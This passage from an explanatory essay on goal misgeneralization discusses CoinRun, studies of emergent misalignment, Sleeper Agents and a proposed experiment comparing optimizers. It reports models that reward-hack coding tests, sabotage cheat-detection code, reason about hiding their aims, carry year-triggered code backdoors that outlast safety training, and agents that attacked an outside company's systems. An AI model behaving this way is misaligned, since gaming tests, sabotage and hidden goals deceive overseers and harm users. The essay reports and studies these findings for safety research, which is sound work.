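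When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. As with the lamp and the button, gradient descent corrected the proxy once some examples separated it from the intended goal. CoinRun confirms that ties between goals occur in networks and that training can settle on the wrong goal. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens when developers have tried to break the ties.

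It also doesn't establish what the agent's inner objective is. The agent might represent the end of the level as a goal, or it might merely have a habit of moving right. Its behavior would be similar in most levels either way, so researchers could tell which is true only by examining the network's internals, as was done with the Sokoban agent.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers found a broader kind of misgeneralization in language models. They gave a pretrained model documents or prompts describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

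The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning described hiding its real aims behind a friendly reply.

The cheating reflects a fault in the score, because the tests rewarded it. The sabotage is better evidence that training on one thing can produce a drive toward another, because the tests didn't reward it. But the experiment was designed to make cheating likely, so the percentages don't apply to models that companies release.

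When the researchers in this study changed the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable, its misbehaviour on other tasks fell by 75 to 90 percent, although it still cheated almost every time it could. Training rewarded the same actions as before, but they no longer broke the rules. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways, and that rewarding it for forbidden cheating strengthened a generally dishonest character.

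Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, had found the same pattern without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

This doesn't fit the evolutionary argument very well. By that argument, training should produce drives toward things that correlated with a high score, as sweetness correlated with calories. Hostility to users didn't help the model cheat, and it seems to have emerged because human writing associates hostility with cheating. Hitchhiking genes are a closer biological parallel, but a genome has no counterpart to the text that linked the two. The comparison with evolution led people to expect unintended goals, which the experiment did find, but they couldn't have predicted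 from it that one sentence permitting the cheating would remove most of those goals.

A case from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of an outside company. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be interest in how the test's scorer worked rather than a wish to steal the answers.

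Training may have given the agents a drive toward the scoring process itself. But they might also have tried to understand the scorer in order to get a high score, or to find out what an unclear task required. All of these motives might have produced the same behaviour, and judging motives from what agents do and write is uncertain. Animals never had the option of studying a scorer, because natural selection has none that a wolf could inspect.

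### Good behaviour that spreads, and bad behaviour that training removes

The behaviour that developers intended can also generalise. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained models almost entirely on instructions in English. The models also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in the training data. A network that had learned only the narrowest rule consistent with its rewards wouldn't have done this.

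The withdrawn argument's author argues in the comments that when a network generalizes badly, the result is often just noise, and that most ways of being wrong don't steer the world toward anything. Dangerous misgeneralization needs competence as well as a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had both, but its goal was harmless.

Unwanted traits can also be easy to remove. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restored normal behaviour in models that had turned hostile after narrow fine-tuning by training them on a few hundred harmless examples. If the hostility belongs to a character the model learned from text, a little training on a different character's behaviour may be enough to switch the model to that character.

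MacDiarmid and colleagues had less success with ordinary safety training, which used conversations. Their model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked. For an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

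The researchers installed that behaviour deliberately, so it isn't evidence that such triggers arise by themselves. It does illustrate a limit on removing them. If the safety training never mentions 2024, the flaw doesn't increase the loss during that training, so gradient descent gets almost no signal to change it.

### One ambiguous task, two optimizers

All these experiments used gradients, so they can't show whether selection would produce different goals. A more direct test would train the same network on the same ambiguous task with both methods. The studies by Qiu, Abdi, Hoy and their colleagues trained language models with both methods, but they compared accuracy, forgetting and how far the weights moved, not which goal each method produced when two goals fit the training equally well. There may be no published experiment that makes that comparison.

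A comment on *Selection for selectability* points to a 2018 paper by Lehman and colleagues, which argues that evolution strategies do more than roughly estimate a gradient, because they favour weights for which nearby weights also score well. If two goals score equally well in training but one is more robust to random changes in the weights, evolution strategies might therefore reach that goal more often than gradient descent does.

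CoinRun would be a suitable task. Researchers could create 50 pairs of agents, each pair starting from its own set of random weights. They would train one agent in each pair with policy gradients and the other with evolution strategies, keeping the coin at the right-hand end throughout. To compare goals rather than skill, they would stop training each agent when it reached the same success rate. They would then move the coin and count how many agents in each group still went to it. If 10 of the 50 gradient-trained agents and 25 of the 50 evolved agents did so, the gap would be more than three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

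In the lamp and button example, gradient descent preserves the network's initial preference for the button, a difference of 0.4, while under evolution strategies it drifts. With a step size of 0.01 and 30 trials per step, the difference would have a standard deviation across runs of about 0.14 after 3,000 steps and 0.45 after 30,000. After 30,000 steps, nearly one run in five would be more attracted to light than to the button. The average goal would be the same under both methods, but individual networks would vary more under evolution strategies. The researchers should therefore train several agents from each set of starting weights and compare how much they vary, as well as their averages.

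If the methods did produce different goals, random drift in the weights might be the whole reason. Researchers could test this by training another group of agents with gradients plus enough random noise to move the weights as far as evolution strategies do. If these agents ended up with the same goals as those trained by evolution strategies, the noise would explain the difference. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be how each method assigns credit to particular weights.

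This would still leave out the search space, which Pope and Byrnes consider more important than the update procedure. To test it, researchers would need a group of agents that start life untrained. Selection would act only on a small set of numbers specifying each agent's innate rewards and learning rule, and everything the agent learned would be lost when its life ended. If only these agents ran past the coin, the human case would be a poor guide to networks whose weights training adjusts directly. If all the groups ran past it about equally often, the details of the optimizer would matter less for this task than where the coin was placed in the training levels.
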